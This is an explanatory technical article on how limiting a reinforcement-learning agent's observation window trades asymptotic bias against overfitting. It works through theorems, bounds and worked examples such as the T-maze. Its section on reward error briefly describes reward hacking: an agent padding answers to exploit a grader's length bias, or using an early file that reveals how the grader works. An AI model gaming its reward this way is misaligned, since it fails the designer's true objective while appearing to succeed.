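# Does restricting an agent's observation history reduce overfitting to a noisy reward?

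## What it means to restrict an agent's observation history

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives observations from its surroundings, takes actions, and is trained to increase a numerical reward. Game-playing programs, robot controllers, and many of the language models that now write code and use software tools are trained this way. A single observation seldom gives an agent all the information it needs, so its designer has to decide how much of the past it can use when choosing its next action. A longer history gives the agent more information, but also more opportunities to learn patterns that held in its training data by accident and will not hold again.

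Limiting an agent to its recent observations may help it avoid some of those accidental patterns, but it may also discard an observation that the best behaviour needs. This tradeoff matters more when the reward is unreliable, because training can then fit the agent to errors in the reward as well.

The T-maze is a small task that is the usual illustration of what an agent loses when its observation history is restricted. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) describes the version that later work still draws on. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. Turning the correct way at the junction earns a reward of 4, while turning the wrong way earns −0.1, as does any step on which the agent stands still. The goal changes sides at random between episodes (runs through the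 maze). An agent that still has the sign available at the junction can earn 4 every time, but without it the agent can only guess and will average 1.95.

### The basic terms

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. McGill University's *Lecture 6* (2026), a set of course slides, defines it as a mapping from states to the probability of each possible action. In the T-maze, a perfect policy is to walk east to the junction and then turn the way the sign pointed.

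The maze is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only clues to the true state. Here, the true state is the agent's position and the side the goal is on. The agent sees three digits: 011 or 110 at the sign, 101 everywhere in the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The junction looks the same whichever side the goal is on. In general, the latest observation and action in a POMDP are not enough to predict the next observation and reward, as *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) formally states.

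The observation history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. The observation window is the most recent part of that history that the agent may use, and its length is written h. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) defines the window as the current observation and the h − 1 pairs of observation and action before it, so an agent with h = 1 sees only the current observation. How long the window must be depends on the task. Tao and colleagues note that researchers usually treat four consecutive frames of an Atari video game as a full description of the situation, although a single frame is not. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) observes that the T-maze requires a window at least as long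 as the corridor.

A window is one kind of state representation, which is a summary φ(H) of the history H that an agent uses to choose its actions. Another is a stored bit, "north" or "south", kept alongside the current observation. In the T-maze, that pair is also a Markov state, meaning that it makes the rest of the history irrelevant to future decisions. According to the McGill slides, how the agent got into a Markov state must not matter for the future, and anything the agent should have remembered counts as part of the state.

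A poor summary of an agent's observations loses the belief state, which is the set of probabilities of the possible true states given those observations. After reading the sign, an agent with its full history assigns probability 1 to one side of the junction and 0 to the other. If its window leaves out the sign, the best it can do is assign one half to each.

### How a longer window invites overfitting

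Bakker also built a noisy maze, in which two of the three digits in the corridor are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1 at every step. Suppose that a learner has records of twenty walks down a corridor of ten such squares, and a window that covers the corridor but stops just short of the sign. Each walk contains about twenty random numbers. There is a better than even chance that at least one of these numbers tracks the side the goal is on, high for one side and low for the other, in fifteen or more of the twenty walks. A policy based on that number would be right in at least three-quarters of the recorded walks but only half of new ones. This does no harm in this maze, where an agent that can't see the sign could only guess anyway, but it does harm when the chance pattern replaces a rule that works.

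François-Lavet and colleagues study this loss in batch reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. They split a trained agent's performance shortfall into asymptotic bias and overfitting, and prove a bound on each. Asymptotic bias is the performance a restricted agent would still lose with unlimited data, as in the example of the forgotten sign. Overfitting is the additional performance it loses because the dataset is finite. A longer window tends to reduce the bias and increase the overfitting.

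In their simulated problems, the agent has 5 possible observations and 2 possible actions, so a policy with h = 1 has 5 distinct inputs. Each extra step in the window adds one earlier observation and one earlier action, which multiplies the number of inputs by 10, giving 50 for h = 2 and 500 for h = 3. The number of possible policies grows much faster, because a policy can assign either action to each input.

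A simple case shows how this affects learning. The dataset holds 1,000 steps, spread evenly over all combinations of input and action. For every input, one action earns half a point more reward on average than the other, but random noise with a standard deviation of 1 obscures the difference. The older observations carry no information. For each input, the learner averages the recorded rewards for each action and picks the action with the higher average.

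| Window length h | Distinct inputs | Possible policies | Rewards on record per input and action | Chance of picking the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 | 100 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 50 | about 10^15 | 10 | 13% |
| 3 | 500 | about 10^150 | 1 | 36% |

The data and the noise are the same in every row. The learner with h = 3 does badly because it treats one situation as 500 separate ones, and so judges each action by a single noisy reward.

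The count is only an upper bound, because many possible windows never occur. In the noise-free T-maze, for example, the corridor always looks the same, so a longer window adds very little variety. The calculation also assumes a learner that keeps a separate entry for every input. A neural network treats similar inputs similarly, which lets it share data between them. Only experiments can show how much this reduces the problem.

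### Two kinds of error in the reward

In the T-maze, the true reward (what the designer wants) coincides with the proxy reward (the measured signal on which the agent trains). Elsewhere the two often differ, and the kind of difference matters. Suppose a grader marks a language model's answers right or wrong and errs at random in one verdict out of five. Correct answers still earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so with enough data the correct ones come out ahead. This is reward noise, which *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines as error that is independent of the question and the answer, given whether the answer is correct. If the grader instead always favours long answers, more data reinforces the preference for length. This is systematic reward error, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger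 it but can't learn to trigger random errors. Many graders are reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that long answers are over-represented among those that human annotators chose. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite bias in several newer reward models, which penalise wordy answers. Length is here a spurious feature, meaning one that goes with reward in training but isn't what the designer wants. An agent that pads its answers to please the grader is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective.

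The definitions alone suggest that a short window should help more against noise than against systematic error. With fewer distinct inputs, there are more rewards to average for each one, which reduces noise. Averaging does not correct a systematic error such as a grader's bias toward longer answers. A short window could still hinder reward hacking that depends on something the agent saw long ago, such as a file opened early in a task that revealed how the grader works. It could not hinder padding, because an agent can write a longer answer without remembering the distant past. This reasoning only covers what is possible, and the experiments may show otherwise.

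### Three interventions that are easily confused

"Restricting the history" can refer to quite different procedures, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The count above describes training with a short window. The learner never sees the older observations, so it cannot select a policy that depends on them, and chance patterns in them cannot influence the result. The agent then acts with the same window it had in training. If the T-maze sign lies outside that window, the agent will at least learn to act without it, by walking to the junction without delay and guessing.

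Truncating the history only at run time does not change training. The agent learns with a long history, and its operator removes old observations later, when the agent is in use. Language-model agents often run this way. Such an agent repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and their output accumulates in its context, the text that the model takes in before each step. Observation masking, for example, replaces old tool outputs in the context with a short placeholder. Truncation can keep the model from acting on a bad habit it learned from accidents in its training data, if the cue for the habit was in the deleted text, but it cannot undo the learning. Truncating only at run time also carries a risk that training with a short window does not. An agent that learned to turn by the sign, and then meets the junction with the sign deleted, is in a situation that never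 arose in training, and nothing in its training determines what it will do.

The purpose of replacing the history with a better summary is to reduce the number of distinct inputs without losing useful information. Tao and colleagues describe a version of Battleship on a five-by-five grid, in which the agent observes only whether its last shot hit. A window of recent shots leaves out the early ones, but a grid marked with every past hit and miss keeps all the useful information. It is also far more compact than the full history, because ten shots at the same ten squares can come in 3.6 million different orders, all of which lead to the same grid. The grid is a Markov state even though it does not show where the remaining ships are, because the earlier observations add no useful information to it.

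In Battleship a person can design the summary by hand. Eberhard and colleagues propose a general-purpose summary, the memory trace, which is a running average of past observations. At each step the new trace is λ times the old trace plus 1 − λ times the new observation, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly past observations fade. For a corridor of eight steps they use λ = 7/8. When the agent reaches the junction, the sign still has a weight of about 4% in the trace, while a window of five steps would give it none. The agent can also learn its own summary, as in Bakker's work, which uses a type of neural network that carries information forward from step to step. According to Bakker, the difficulty is discovering the connection between a piece of information and the much later moment when it becomes relevant. The agent has to discover that connection from data, so a learned summary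 can bring back some of the overfitting that a fixed one avoids.

### Where the evidence comes from

Several fields study these questions, but they measure different things. The mathematical results concern a learner with a fixed dataset and usually a finite list of possible inputs. They hold for every problem that meets their assumptions, so they may be far too pessimistic about any particular one. Reinforcement learning experiments can test neural networks, but many let the agent gather fresh data during training, which lessens the problem that a short window is supposed to solve. Their scores also depend on factors other than memory. Tao and colleagues list network width and the number of parallel environments among the factors that can confound a comparison.

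Experiments with robots and simulated cars often use no reward and instead train the agent to copy recorded demonstrations. Overfitting there means learning a spurious feature of the demonstrator's behaviour, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about faulty rewards. Studies of reward hacking do examine faulty rewards, but mainly those with systematic error, which the averaging argument does little to address. Tests of working language-model agents are closest to current practice, but they typically truncate the history at run time and report how many tasks the agent completes and at what expense. An agent may complete more tasks with a shorter context simply because it contains less clutter, whether or not the agent had overfitted.

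We should therefore expect some disagreement even among sound studies. A short observation window may help a robot that has only fifty recorded runs to learn from, but hinder the same robot once it can practise without limit.

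## The theorem for learning from a fixed dataset

François-Lavet and colleagues express the trade-off between short and long observation windows as two inequalities. For an agent that acts on a summary of its history, one bounds the asymptotic bias and the other bounds the overfitting. Both apply to any summary φ(H) that takes finitely many values, and the observation window is the main example.

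The inequalities use discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, no policy can have a value above Rmax/(1 − γ), which is 20 Rmax when γ = 0.95.

### A model built from counts

The learner replaces each history in the recorded trajectories with its summary. It then estimates the probability that action a leads from one summary to another by dividing the number of times this happened by the number of times the agent took action a at the first summary. It estimates the reward for that step by averaging the recorded rewards. For example, if the agent stepped east from "corridor" 200 times and reached "junction" 20 times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.1.

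The result is a Markov decision process (MDP) whose states are the summaries. An MDP is like a POMDP except that the agent sees the state. François-Lavet and colleagues assume that the learner finds the optimal policy for this MDP. This excludes failures of the learning algorithm from the analysis, so the agent can lose value only because the summary omits information or because the dataset is small.

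### Splitting the shortfall

Let π* be the best policy for an agent with its full history, π_D the policy that the learner gets from dataset D, and π_∞ the policy that it would get from unlimited data. V is a policy's value in the real POMDP, not in the model. Then

V(π*) − V(π_D) = [V(π*) − V(π_∞)] + [V(π_∞) − V(π_D)]

The first bracket is the asymptotic bias. The second, averaged over the datasets the learner might have received, is the overfitting. The equation holds for any summary, because it only subtracts V(π_∞) and adds it back.

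The policy π_∞ is the one that looks best in the model, which need not be the best policy that the window allows. The asymptotic bias therefore includes any error that remains in the model after unlimited data, as well as the performance lost because of the missing information.

### The bound on asymptotic bias

François-Lavet and colleagues measure what a summary φ(H) omits by comparing the belief state given the full history H with the belief state given only φ(H). The distance between the two is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all hidden states. It ranges from 0, when the beliefs are identical, to 2, when they assign probability to entirely different states. A summary is an ε-sufficient statistic if this distance is at most ε for every possible history. If ε = 0, the summary is a sufficient statistic and preserves the belief state exactly.

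At the junction of the T-maze, losing the sign changes the agent's belief about the two possible goals from 1 and 0 to one half each, a distance of 1. The distance is greater in the corridor, where an agent with h = 1 does not know which square it is on. With ten squares and two possible goals, its belief can be 1.9 away from the full-history belief. ε measures all lost knowledge of the hidden state, including the agent's position in the corridor, which it does not need because walking east is right on every square.

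Theorem 1 states that, for every history,

asymptotic bias ≤ 2εRmax / (1 − γ)³

The proof begins with two histories that share a summary. Each one's belief lies within ε of the belief for that summary, so the two lie within 2ε of each other. For any fixed plan of future behaviour, the value of an action after a history is an average over hidden states, weighted by the belief. Moving from one belief to the other shifts at most ε of probability between hidden states, and the values of any two hidden states differ by at most Rmax/(1 − γ), so the average changes by at most εRmax/(1 − γ). The same bound holds when each history has its own best plan, because that plan is at least as good there as the other history's best plan.

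The last step uses a lemma from *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017). The lemma shows that if a learner merges situations whose optimal action values differ by at most x, the optimal policy of the merged model loses at most 2x/(1 − γ)² in the original problem. Setting x = εRmax/(1 − γ) gives the theorem.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound comes from the range of possible values, another from the build-up of small errors in the merged model, and a third from the agent being able to repeat a poor choice at every step. With γ = 0.95, each factor multiplies the bound by 20.

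### The bound on overfitting

Theorem 3 assumes that the dataset holds n independent transitions for every possible pair of summary and action. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π_∞) − V(π_D) ≤ 2Rmax/(1 − γ)² · √( (1/2n) · ln( 2|φ(H)| |A|^(1+|φ(H)|) / δ ) )

Here |φ(H)| is the number of distinct summaries, |A| is the number of actions, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the accepted chance of drawing a dataset for which the bound fails.

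The proof uses the fact that π_D is the best policy in the model that the learner built from D. It can be worse than π_∞ in reality only if the model overestimates the value of π_D or underestimates the value of π_∞. The loss is therefore at most twice the model's largest error in the value of either policy. That error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the model's largest one-step lookahead error.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the one-step error. If n independent draws all lie in a range of width w, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²/w²). Each draw here is a recorded reward plus the discounted value of the summary that followed, so w is Rmax/(1 − γ). The inequality holds even when the rewards are noisy, as long as they stay within their range and the draws are independent.

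This inequality covers a single summary-action pair and a single policy fixed in advance. But the learner uses the data to choose π_D, and tends to choose a policy that, by chance, looks better in the data than it really is. The proof therefore makes the inequality hold for all pairs and all policies simultaneously. There are |φ(H)| · |A| pairs and |A|^|φ(H)| policies, and their product is the large number inside the logarithm. The number of possible policies in the bound directly measures the opportunity to overfit.

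### A million transitions

The simulated problems of François-Lavet and colleagues, which have 5 observations and 2 actions, illustrate the size of these bounds. The example uses γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, and a million transitions divided evenly among the pairs of summary and action.

| Window length h | Distinct summaries | Transitions per pair (n) | Overfitting bound | Total transitions for a bound of 1 Rmax |
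|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100,000 | 5.5 Rmax | 30 million |
| 2 | 50 | 10,000 | 37 Rmax | 1.4 billion |
| 3 | 500 | 1,000 | 338 Rmax | 114 billion |

No policy can have a value above 20 Rmax, so none can lose more than that. The bounds for h = 2 and h = 3 therefore add no information. The bound for h = 1 limits the loss to about a quarter of this maximum, even with a million transitions for ten table entries.

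The bias bound is weaker still. With γ = 0.95 it equals 16,000εRmax, which is below the ceiling only if ε is less than 0.00125. A summary with so small an ε misplaces at most 0.0625% of the probability, for example by giving a hidden state a 50.06% chance when the full history gives it 50%. Few windows that leave out anything relevant will meet this condition. In the T-maze, forgetting the sign gives a bound of at least 16,000Rmax, but the actual loss at the junction is 2.05, about half of Rmax.

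Once there are many summaries, the overfitting bound grows almost in proportion to their number, because more summaries leave less data for each pair and increase the number of policies. Each extra step in the window multiplies the number of summaries by ten, so keeping the bound fixed takes roughly a hundred times as much data. The bound grows more slowly if most windows never occur, and a designer can check whether this is the case by counting the distinct windows in the dataset.

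A designer cannot use the bounds to choose h, even by minimising their sum. In the example, moving from h = 1 to h = 2 raises the overfitting bound by about 32 Rmax, but reducing ε by only 0.002 lowers the bias bound by as much. The sum would therefore favour the longer window for almost any gain in information, because the bias bound is the looser of the two. François-Lavet and colleagues mention combining the bounds, but consider it usually more useful to test candidate policies on trajectories held back from training.

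### Where the overfitting proof needs a Markov summary

The theorem is about value in the real POMDP, but the proof in the paper's appendix establishes less than that. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the recorded reward plus the discounted real value of the next summary, and assumes that the true mean of this quantity is the real value of the action. This assumption can fail because the real value of a summary is an average over all the histories that share it, and the histories that reach it from one particular summary may be better or worse than that average. When they are, the mean differs from the action's real value, however large n is.

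The step is valid if the summary is Markov. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which an agent can plan with a summary as if it were the true state. Given the next action, the summary must predict both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. They give a finite window of past observations and actions as a simple example of a summary that can fail these conditions. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, use the same Hoeffding step in a proof about MDPs, where it is sound because the agent sees a Markov state. If a window replaces the state, the argument limits overfitting only inside the compressed model, which is the model that unlimited data would give.

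The T-maze shows how inaccurate the compressed model can be. Suppose the corridor has ten squares, the agent has h = 1, and the data come from a walker that steps east or west at random until it reaches the junction and then guesses. On average the walker takes 55 steps east from corridor squares per walk, and only the last of them reaches the junction. The compressed model therefore gives a step east a 1 in 55 chance of reaching the junction from anywhere in the corridor. Guessing at the junction earns 1.95 on average, so with γ = 0.95 always walking east is worth 0.50 in the model. In the real maze it is worth at least 1.17 from every square, and 1.37 on average over the squares that the walker visits. More data will not correct this error, because 1 in 55 is the correct frequency for that walker.

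The error can change what the agent does. Suppose every corridor square has a side exit that ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the random walker rarely uses it. An agent with unlimited data from this walker will take the exit, because walking east is worth only 0.50 in the model. If the walker had gone almost straight to the junction, the frequency would have been about 1 in 10, walking east would have been worth 1.28 in the model, and the agent would rightly have walked on. So the asymptotic bias depends on the policy that collected the data.

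The same maze becomes a counterexample to Theorem 3 as stated if the exit's reward is set very slightly below the value of walking east in the compressed model. With unlimited data, the agent walks east. With a finite dataset, the recorded frequency will be slightly above or below 1 in 55, and in about half of all datasets the exit will look better. The agent then loses at least 0.67 in real value. The theorem's bound falls towards zero as n grows, but for any n the exit's reward can be set so close to the value of walking east that the data do not reliably show which option is better. For large n, the inequality therefore fails for about half of all datasets, when it should fail for at most 5%.

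Theorem 1 does not have this problem, because its proof compares values that come from the full history, which is always Markov. Theorem 3 needs an extra term for the difference between a policy's value in the compressed model and its value in reality. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds this difference for episodes of fixed length and any policy that acts on the summary. The bound is the summary's reward error times the episode length, plus its transition error times half the square of that length. A corrected Theorem 3 would include this term twice, once for each of the two policies it compares. The term does not shrink with more data, so a short window that is far from Markov loses part of its guaranteed protection against overfitting.

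The difference largely disappears when the data come from the policy under evaluation. *Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) proves that a compressed model of this kind can then give the policy's correct value in the limit. In the maze with the straight walker, the model's value for walking east from the first corridor square exactly matches the real 1.17 when each recorded step is weighted by its discount. Batch learning seldom meets this condition, because its purpose is to find a better policy than the one that collected the data.

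### Independent samples and finite tables

Theorem 3 also requires independent transitions, but transitions in recorded trajectories are not independent. Two successive windows with h = 3 share two of their three observations. Even without overlap, a summary that merges different hidden states can make samples depend on one another. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) demonstrate this in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a four-state MDP in which two states look the same to the agent. Where the agent goes when it first leaves the merged pair affects which of the two states it returns to, and therefore where it goes next.

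Starre and colleagues solve the problem for an agent that gathers its own data. They replace the usual inequality for independent samples with one for martingales, which are sequences whose next change averages zero given everything so far. This allows each sample to depend on earlier ones. The resulting guarantee includes an error for the summary itself, which remains however much data the agent gathers. A learner with many separate trajectories could more crudely use one transition from each trajectory for each pair of summary and action, but this discards most of the data.

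The requirement of n transitions for every pair is harder to satisfy. A competent agent rarely takes bad actions, so its records contain few examples of them. The rarest pair determines the bound, so if one pair in the h = 3 example appears only ten times, n falls from 1,000 to 10 and the bound rises from 338 to about 3,400 Rmax. If a possible pair never appears, the theorem gives no bound.

Finally, the theorem counts the entries in a table. This count is not meaningful for camera images or pages of text, which have so many possible values that almost every window is unique. François-Lavet and colleagues note that a finer measure of complexity could replace the count of policies, but they expect little practical benefit for neural networks, which often generalise well even though they have enough parameters to fit almost anything. They suggest instead applying the theorems to the summary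 that a network's early layers compute, since those layers can also discard an observation that later layers need.

### Choosing between summaries with a test

An earlier theorem already contained much of this trade-off. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that merges the states of an MDP into groups. They bound its total loss by

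2/(1 − γ)² · (approximation error + estimation error)

The approximation error measures how much the rewards and transitions of states in a group differ from the group's average. It does not depend on the dataset's size. The estimation error is Rmax/(1 − γ) · √( (1/2n) · ln(2 · groups · actions / δ) ), where n is the number of samples for the rarest group-action pair.

This bound applies to the real problem because the approximation error accounts for the difference between the compressed model and reality. It also has no term for the number of policies, because the proof compares the estimated model with one fixed target, the optimal values of the compressed model, and so does not need to cover every policy that the data might select. However, it has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). If we treat full histories as the states and windows as the groups, the estimation part is 88, 326 and 1,165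 Rmax for the three windows in the table. These values are all larger than those from Theorem 3, but the estimation part grows more slowly with the number of groups and is smaller than Theorem 3's bound from h = 5 onwards.

The paper's main contribution is a way to choose between a coarse summary and a finer one without knowing the approximation error of either. The learner solves the model built on the coarse summary, which gives it a value for each action. It then recomputes those values one step ahead using the data grouped by the finer summary. If no value changes by more than twice the finer summary's estimation error, computed with δ/3 in place of δ, the learner keeps the coarse summary. Otherwise it adopts the finer one.

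Observation windows suit this test because each longer window subdivides the shorter one. With the million transitions above, the learner would move from h = 1 to h = 2 only if some action value changed by at least 0.87 Rmax, and from h = 2 to h = 3 only if one changed by at least 3.1 Rmax. Both thresholds are well below the 20 Rmax ceiling, so the test can be useful even where the bounds are too loose to be informative. Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss bound for the chosen summary exceeds that of the better one by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − γ). Their proof assumes independent samples, and they acknowledge that data from an exploring agent do not strictly meet this assumption.

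The obvious alternative is to score each policy on held-out trajectories. Importance sampling does this without bias, but it can use a trajectory to score a fixed policy only if the recorded actions match those the policy would have taken. If the actions were chosen at random from two options at each of 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million matches throughout. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider the method practical mainly for short tasks. A learner can instead score policies in a model built from the held-out data, but building that model also requires choosing a summary, which was the original problem.

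### Lowering the discount factor

A designer can also reduce overfitting by making the agent plan less far ahead. The agent trains with a discount factor Γ lower than the real task's γ, which gives less weight to distant rewards. This adds bias because some distant rewards matter, but it reduces the effect of model errors, which accumulate as the agent plans further ahead.

In 2009, Petrik and Scherrer tested lower discount factors on Tetris in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*. Every cleared line in Tetris counts equally whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor is 1. Their agent cleared about 4,000 lines per game when trained with that factor and a little over 20,000 when trained with a factor between 0.84 and 0.88, although the score still counted all lines equally.

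Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into the error from the changed discount and the error from an approximate value function. The bound on the sum of these errors is often smallest at an intermediate discount factor. They do not think this fully explains the Tetris result, because the standard bounds can overstate the error a thousandfold when γ = 0.999. They also suggest that discounting removes more error than reward in Tetris, because rewards are sparse, arriving about once every 2.5 moves, while approximation errors arise at every move. These errors come from a value function too simple to fit the game, so the result is not direct evidence about small datasets.

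The planning-horizon paper by Jiang and colleagues makes the connection to limited data. They fix the rewards of an MDP and count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If Γ = 0 and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state. The set of candidates never shrinks as Γ rises, and it eventually includes almost every policy. A low discount factor therefore restricts the choice of policies, much as a short window does. Their bound on the total loss is

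(γ − Γ)Rmax / ((1 − γ)(1 − Γ)) + 2Rmax/(1 − Γ)² · √( (1/2n) · ln(2 · states · actions · candidate policies / δ) )

The first term is the bias from not planning far enough ahead, and it is zero when Γ = γ. The second term is the overfitting, and it has the same form as Theorem 3.

The two restrictions can partly replace each other. In the million-transition example, if we treat the windows as Markov and count every policy, the training discount that minimizes this bound for h = 1 is the true value of 0.95. For h = 2 it is about 0.81, which lowers the bound from 37 to 17 Rmax. For h = 3 it is 0, so the agent ignores the future, and the bound is 19.8 Rmax. These bounds are too close to the ceiling to guarantee much, but they show that an agent with a longer window and the same data may need to plan less far ahead.

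Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and slightly noisy rewards. The true discount factor was 0.99. With datasets of 5 to 50 short trajectories, the best training discount was well below 0.99 on average, and it rose with more data. Choosing Γ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and scores the result on the rest, performed nearly as well as the best fixed setting at every dataset size.

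Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, object that these bounds ignore the structure of the task. Their bound is smaller when actions have little influence on what happens next, or when the starting state makes little difference to future reward. They also prove that an agent's actions have no more influence over its summaries than over the underlying states, which is a reason to expect shorter planning to do less harm under partial observability. Their analysis assumes a summary that preserves the belief state, so it does not cover a window that omits information needed to determine that state.

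The argument for a lower discount factor is weaker when the reward is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues' count of policies requires known rewards. If the rewards can vary along with the transitions, any policy can be optimal at any discount factor, so lowering it no longer reduces the count. For learned rewards they use Rademacher complexity instead, which measures how closely the values of some policy can match random signs attached to the data. It rose steadily with the discount factor in their simulations, but they leave a general proof to future work. A shorter window, however, reduces the count in Theorem 3 whether or not the learner knows the reward, because it leaves fewer possible policies.

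## What an agent loses by forgetting

Theorem 1 bounds a window's asymptotic bias in terms of ε, the largest error that forgetting causes in the agent's belief, but it doesn't specify how ε depends on the window's length. In the T-maze, a window that falls one step short of reaching back to the sign is no better at the junction than a window of a single step. In many other tasks, a few recent observations are almost as good as the full history, because the old observations go out of date or the recent ones contain the same information.

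### How a wrong belief corrects itself

Probe, a small test problem from *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026), shows how this happens. A hidden state is either A or B and switches with probability 0.05 at each step. The agent can probe the state to get a reading that is right 97.5% of the time.

Suppose one agent remembers a long run of A readings and gives A a probability of 0.9986. A second agent has forgotten everything and gives A a probability of 0.5. Both then probe twice and read A each time. The first agent's belief stays at 0.9986, while the second agent's rises to 0.975 and then to 0.998. After two readings the forgotten history makes almost no difference.

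Each update has two stages. The agent first allows for the chance that the state has switched, then accounts for the new reading. The first stage always narrows the gap between differing beliefs, by 10% in Probe. The second stage usually narrows it too, but a surprising reading can widen it. For example, if the two agents give A probabilities of 0.998 and 0.975 and then read B, those probabilities fall to 0.32 and 0.25, and the gap grows from 0.023 to 0.072.

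Engineers call the rule for updating a belief a filter. A filter is stable if agents that start with different beliefs end up with nearly the same belief after receiving the same observations and taking the same actions.

Filter stability matters for windows because an agent with a window does not know what it would have believed just before the window began. It has to start from a fixed guess and update it with the observations in the window, while an agent with the full history starts from the correct belief and makes the same updates. Let the gap between two beliefs be the share of probability that they place differently, which is at most 1. If each step multiplies the expected gap by at most r, a window of h observations leaves an expected gap of at most r^(h−1). When r is below 1, this bound shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. A trained agent does not have to compute beliefs,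 but the best policy for a window is at least as good as one that does.

### How fast the gap shrinks

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, turned this idea into an explicit rate. They use a result from earlier work on filters, which gives

r = (1 − τ)(2 − ω)

Here τ measures how much the future depends on the present state. The overlap between two states under one action is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If the next-state probabilities are (0, 1/2, 1/2) from one state and (3/4, 0, 1/4) from the other, the overlap is 1/4. τ is the smallest overlap across all pairs of states and all actions. ω is the same quantity for observations, so it is 1 when the sensors reveal nothing and 0 when some pair of states never produces the same observation. The result also requires the starting guess to give some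 probability to every state that might be the true one.

The factor 1 − τ comes from the first stage of the update, and 2 − ω allows for surprising readings that widen the gap. Since 2 − ω is at most 2, the gap is sure to shrink whenever τ is above one half. In Kara and Yüksel's example, the state and action determine a target between −t and t, and random noise is added to it. If the standard deviation of this noise is above 1.5t, r is below 1 with any sensor. If it equals t, keeping r below 1 requires sensor noise at least 1.65 times the largest value of the signal, and at 0.5t it requires 20 times that value. The condition therefore holds mainly in very random environments or with very poor sensors.

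The formula can be far too pessimistic when the sensors are good. Kara and Yüksel tested a problem in which an agent decides when to repair a machine that is either working or broken, using a sensor that is sometimes wrong. In three versions of the problem, r is 1.26, 1.78 and 0.98 (the paper prints the last as 0.7, which doesn't match its own formula). Only the third version meets the condition, yet the loss fell towards zero in all three as the window grew. The second version has the highest r, but its loss fell faster than in the first because its sensor is wrong only 1% of the time. The formula does not account for the fact that an accurate sensor makes old readings redundant.

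Under the paper's own estimates, the 2020 theorem applies only to discount factors below 0.2, whereas the machine experiments used 0.8. With a discount factor below 0.2, a reward two steps ahead counts for less than 4% of an immediate one.

Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, removed that restriction by building the approximate model directly from the windows. They also proved that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, converges when it treats windows as states. Substituting the exponential rate into their bound gives, for an agent that starts with a full window and for rewards between 0 and Rmax,

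loss ≤ 4Rmax · r^(h−1) / (1 − γ)²

This bound has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) than Theorem 1 and uses the average belief error instead of the largest. It also holds for any fixed guess the agent starts from. This is relevant to the earlier finding that a window's bias can depend on the policy that collected the data. That policy determines the guess, and where the filter is stable, the effect of the guess shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

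### What the refined bounds guarantee

*Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) improved the result in two ways. Its first bound measures belief errors by how far apart the states are, so mistaking a position for its neighbour counts as a small error. This helps when the state is a continuous quantity such as a position or temperature. Its second bound limits the belief error for every possible sequence of observations, which Theorem 1 requires because its ε covers every history. This second bound requires that every observation be possible in every state, and that the probability of reaching any next state not depend too strongly on the current one.

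One of their examples has four hidden states, two actions and two possible observations. The sensor is wrong with probability 0.3, and τ is one half, so r = 0.7. The table applies their first bound to it, with γ = 0.95 as before. (The formula printed with the example omits the division by (1 − γ)² that their general theorem requires, and the table includes it.)

| Window length h | Average belief gap, at most | Bound on lost reward | Possible windows |
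|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 800 Rmax | 2 |
| 5 | 24% | 192 Rmax | 512 |
| 10 | 4% | 32 Rmax | 524,288 |
| 15 | 0.7% | 5.4 Rmax | 537 million |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.9 Rmax | 550 billion |

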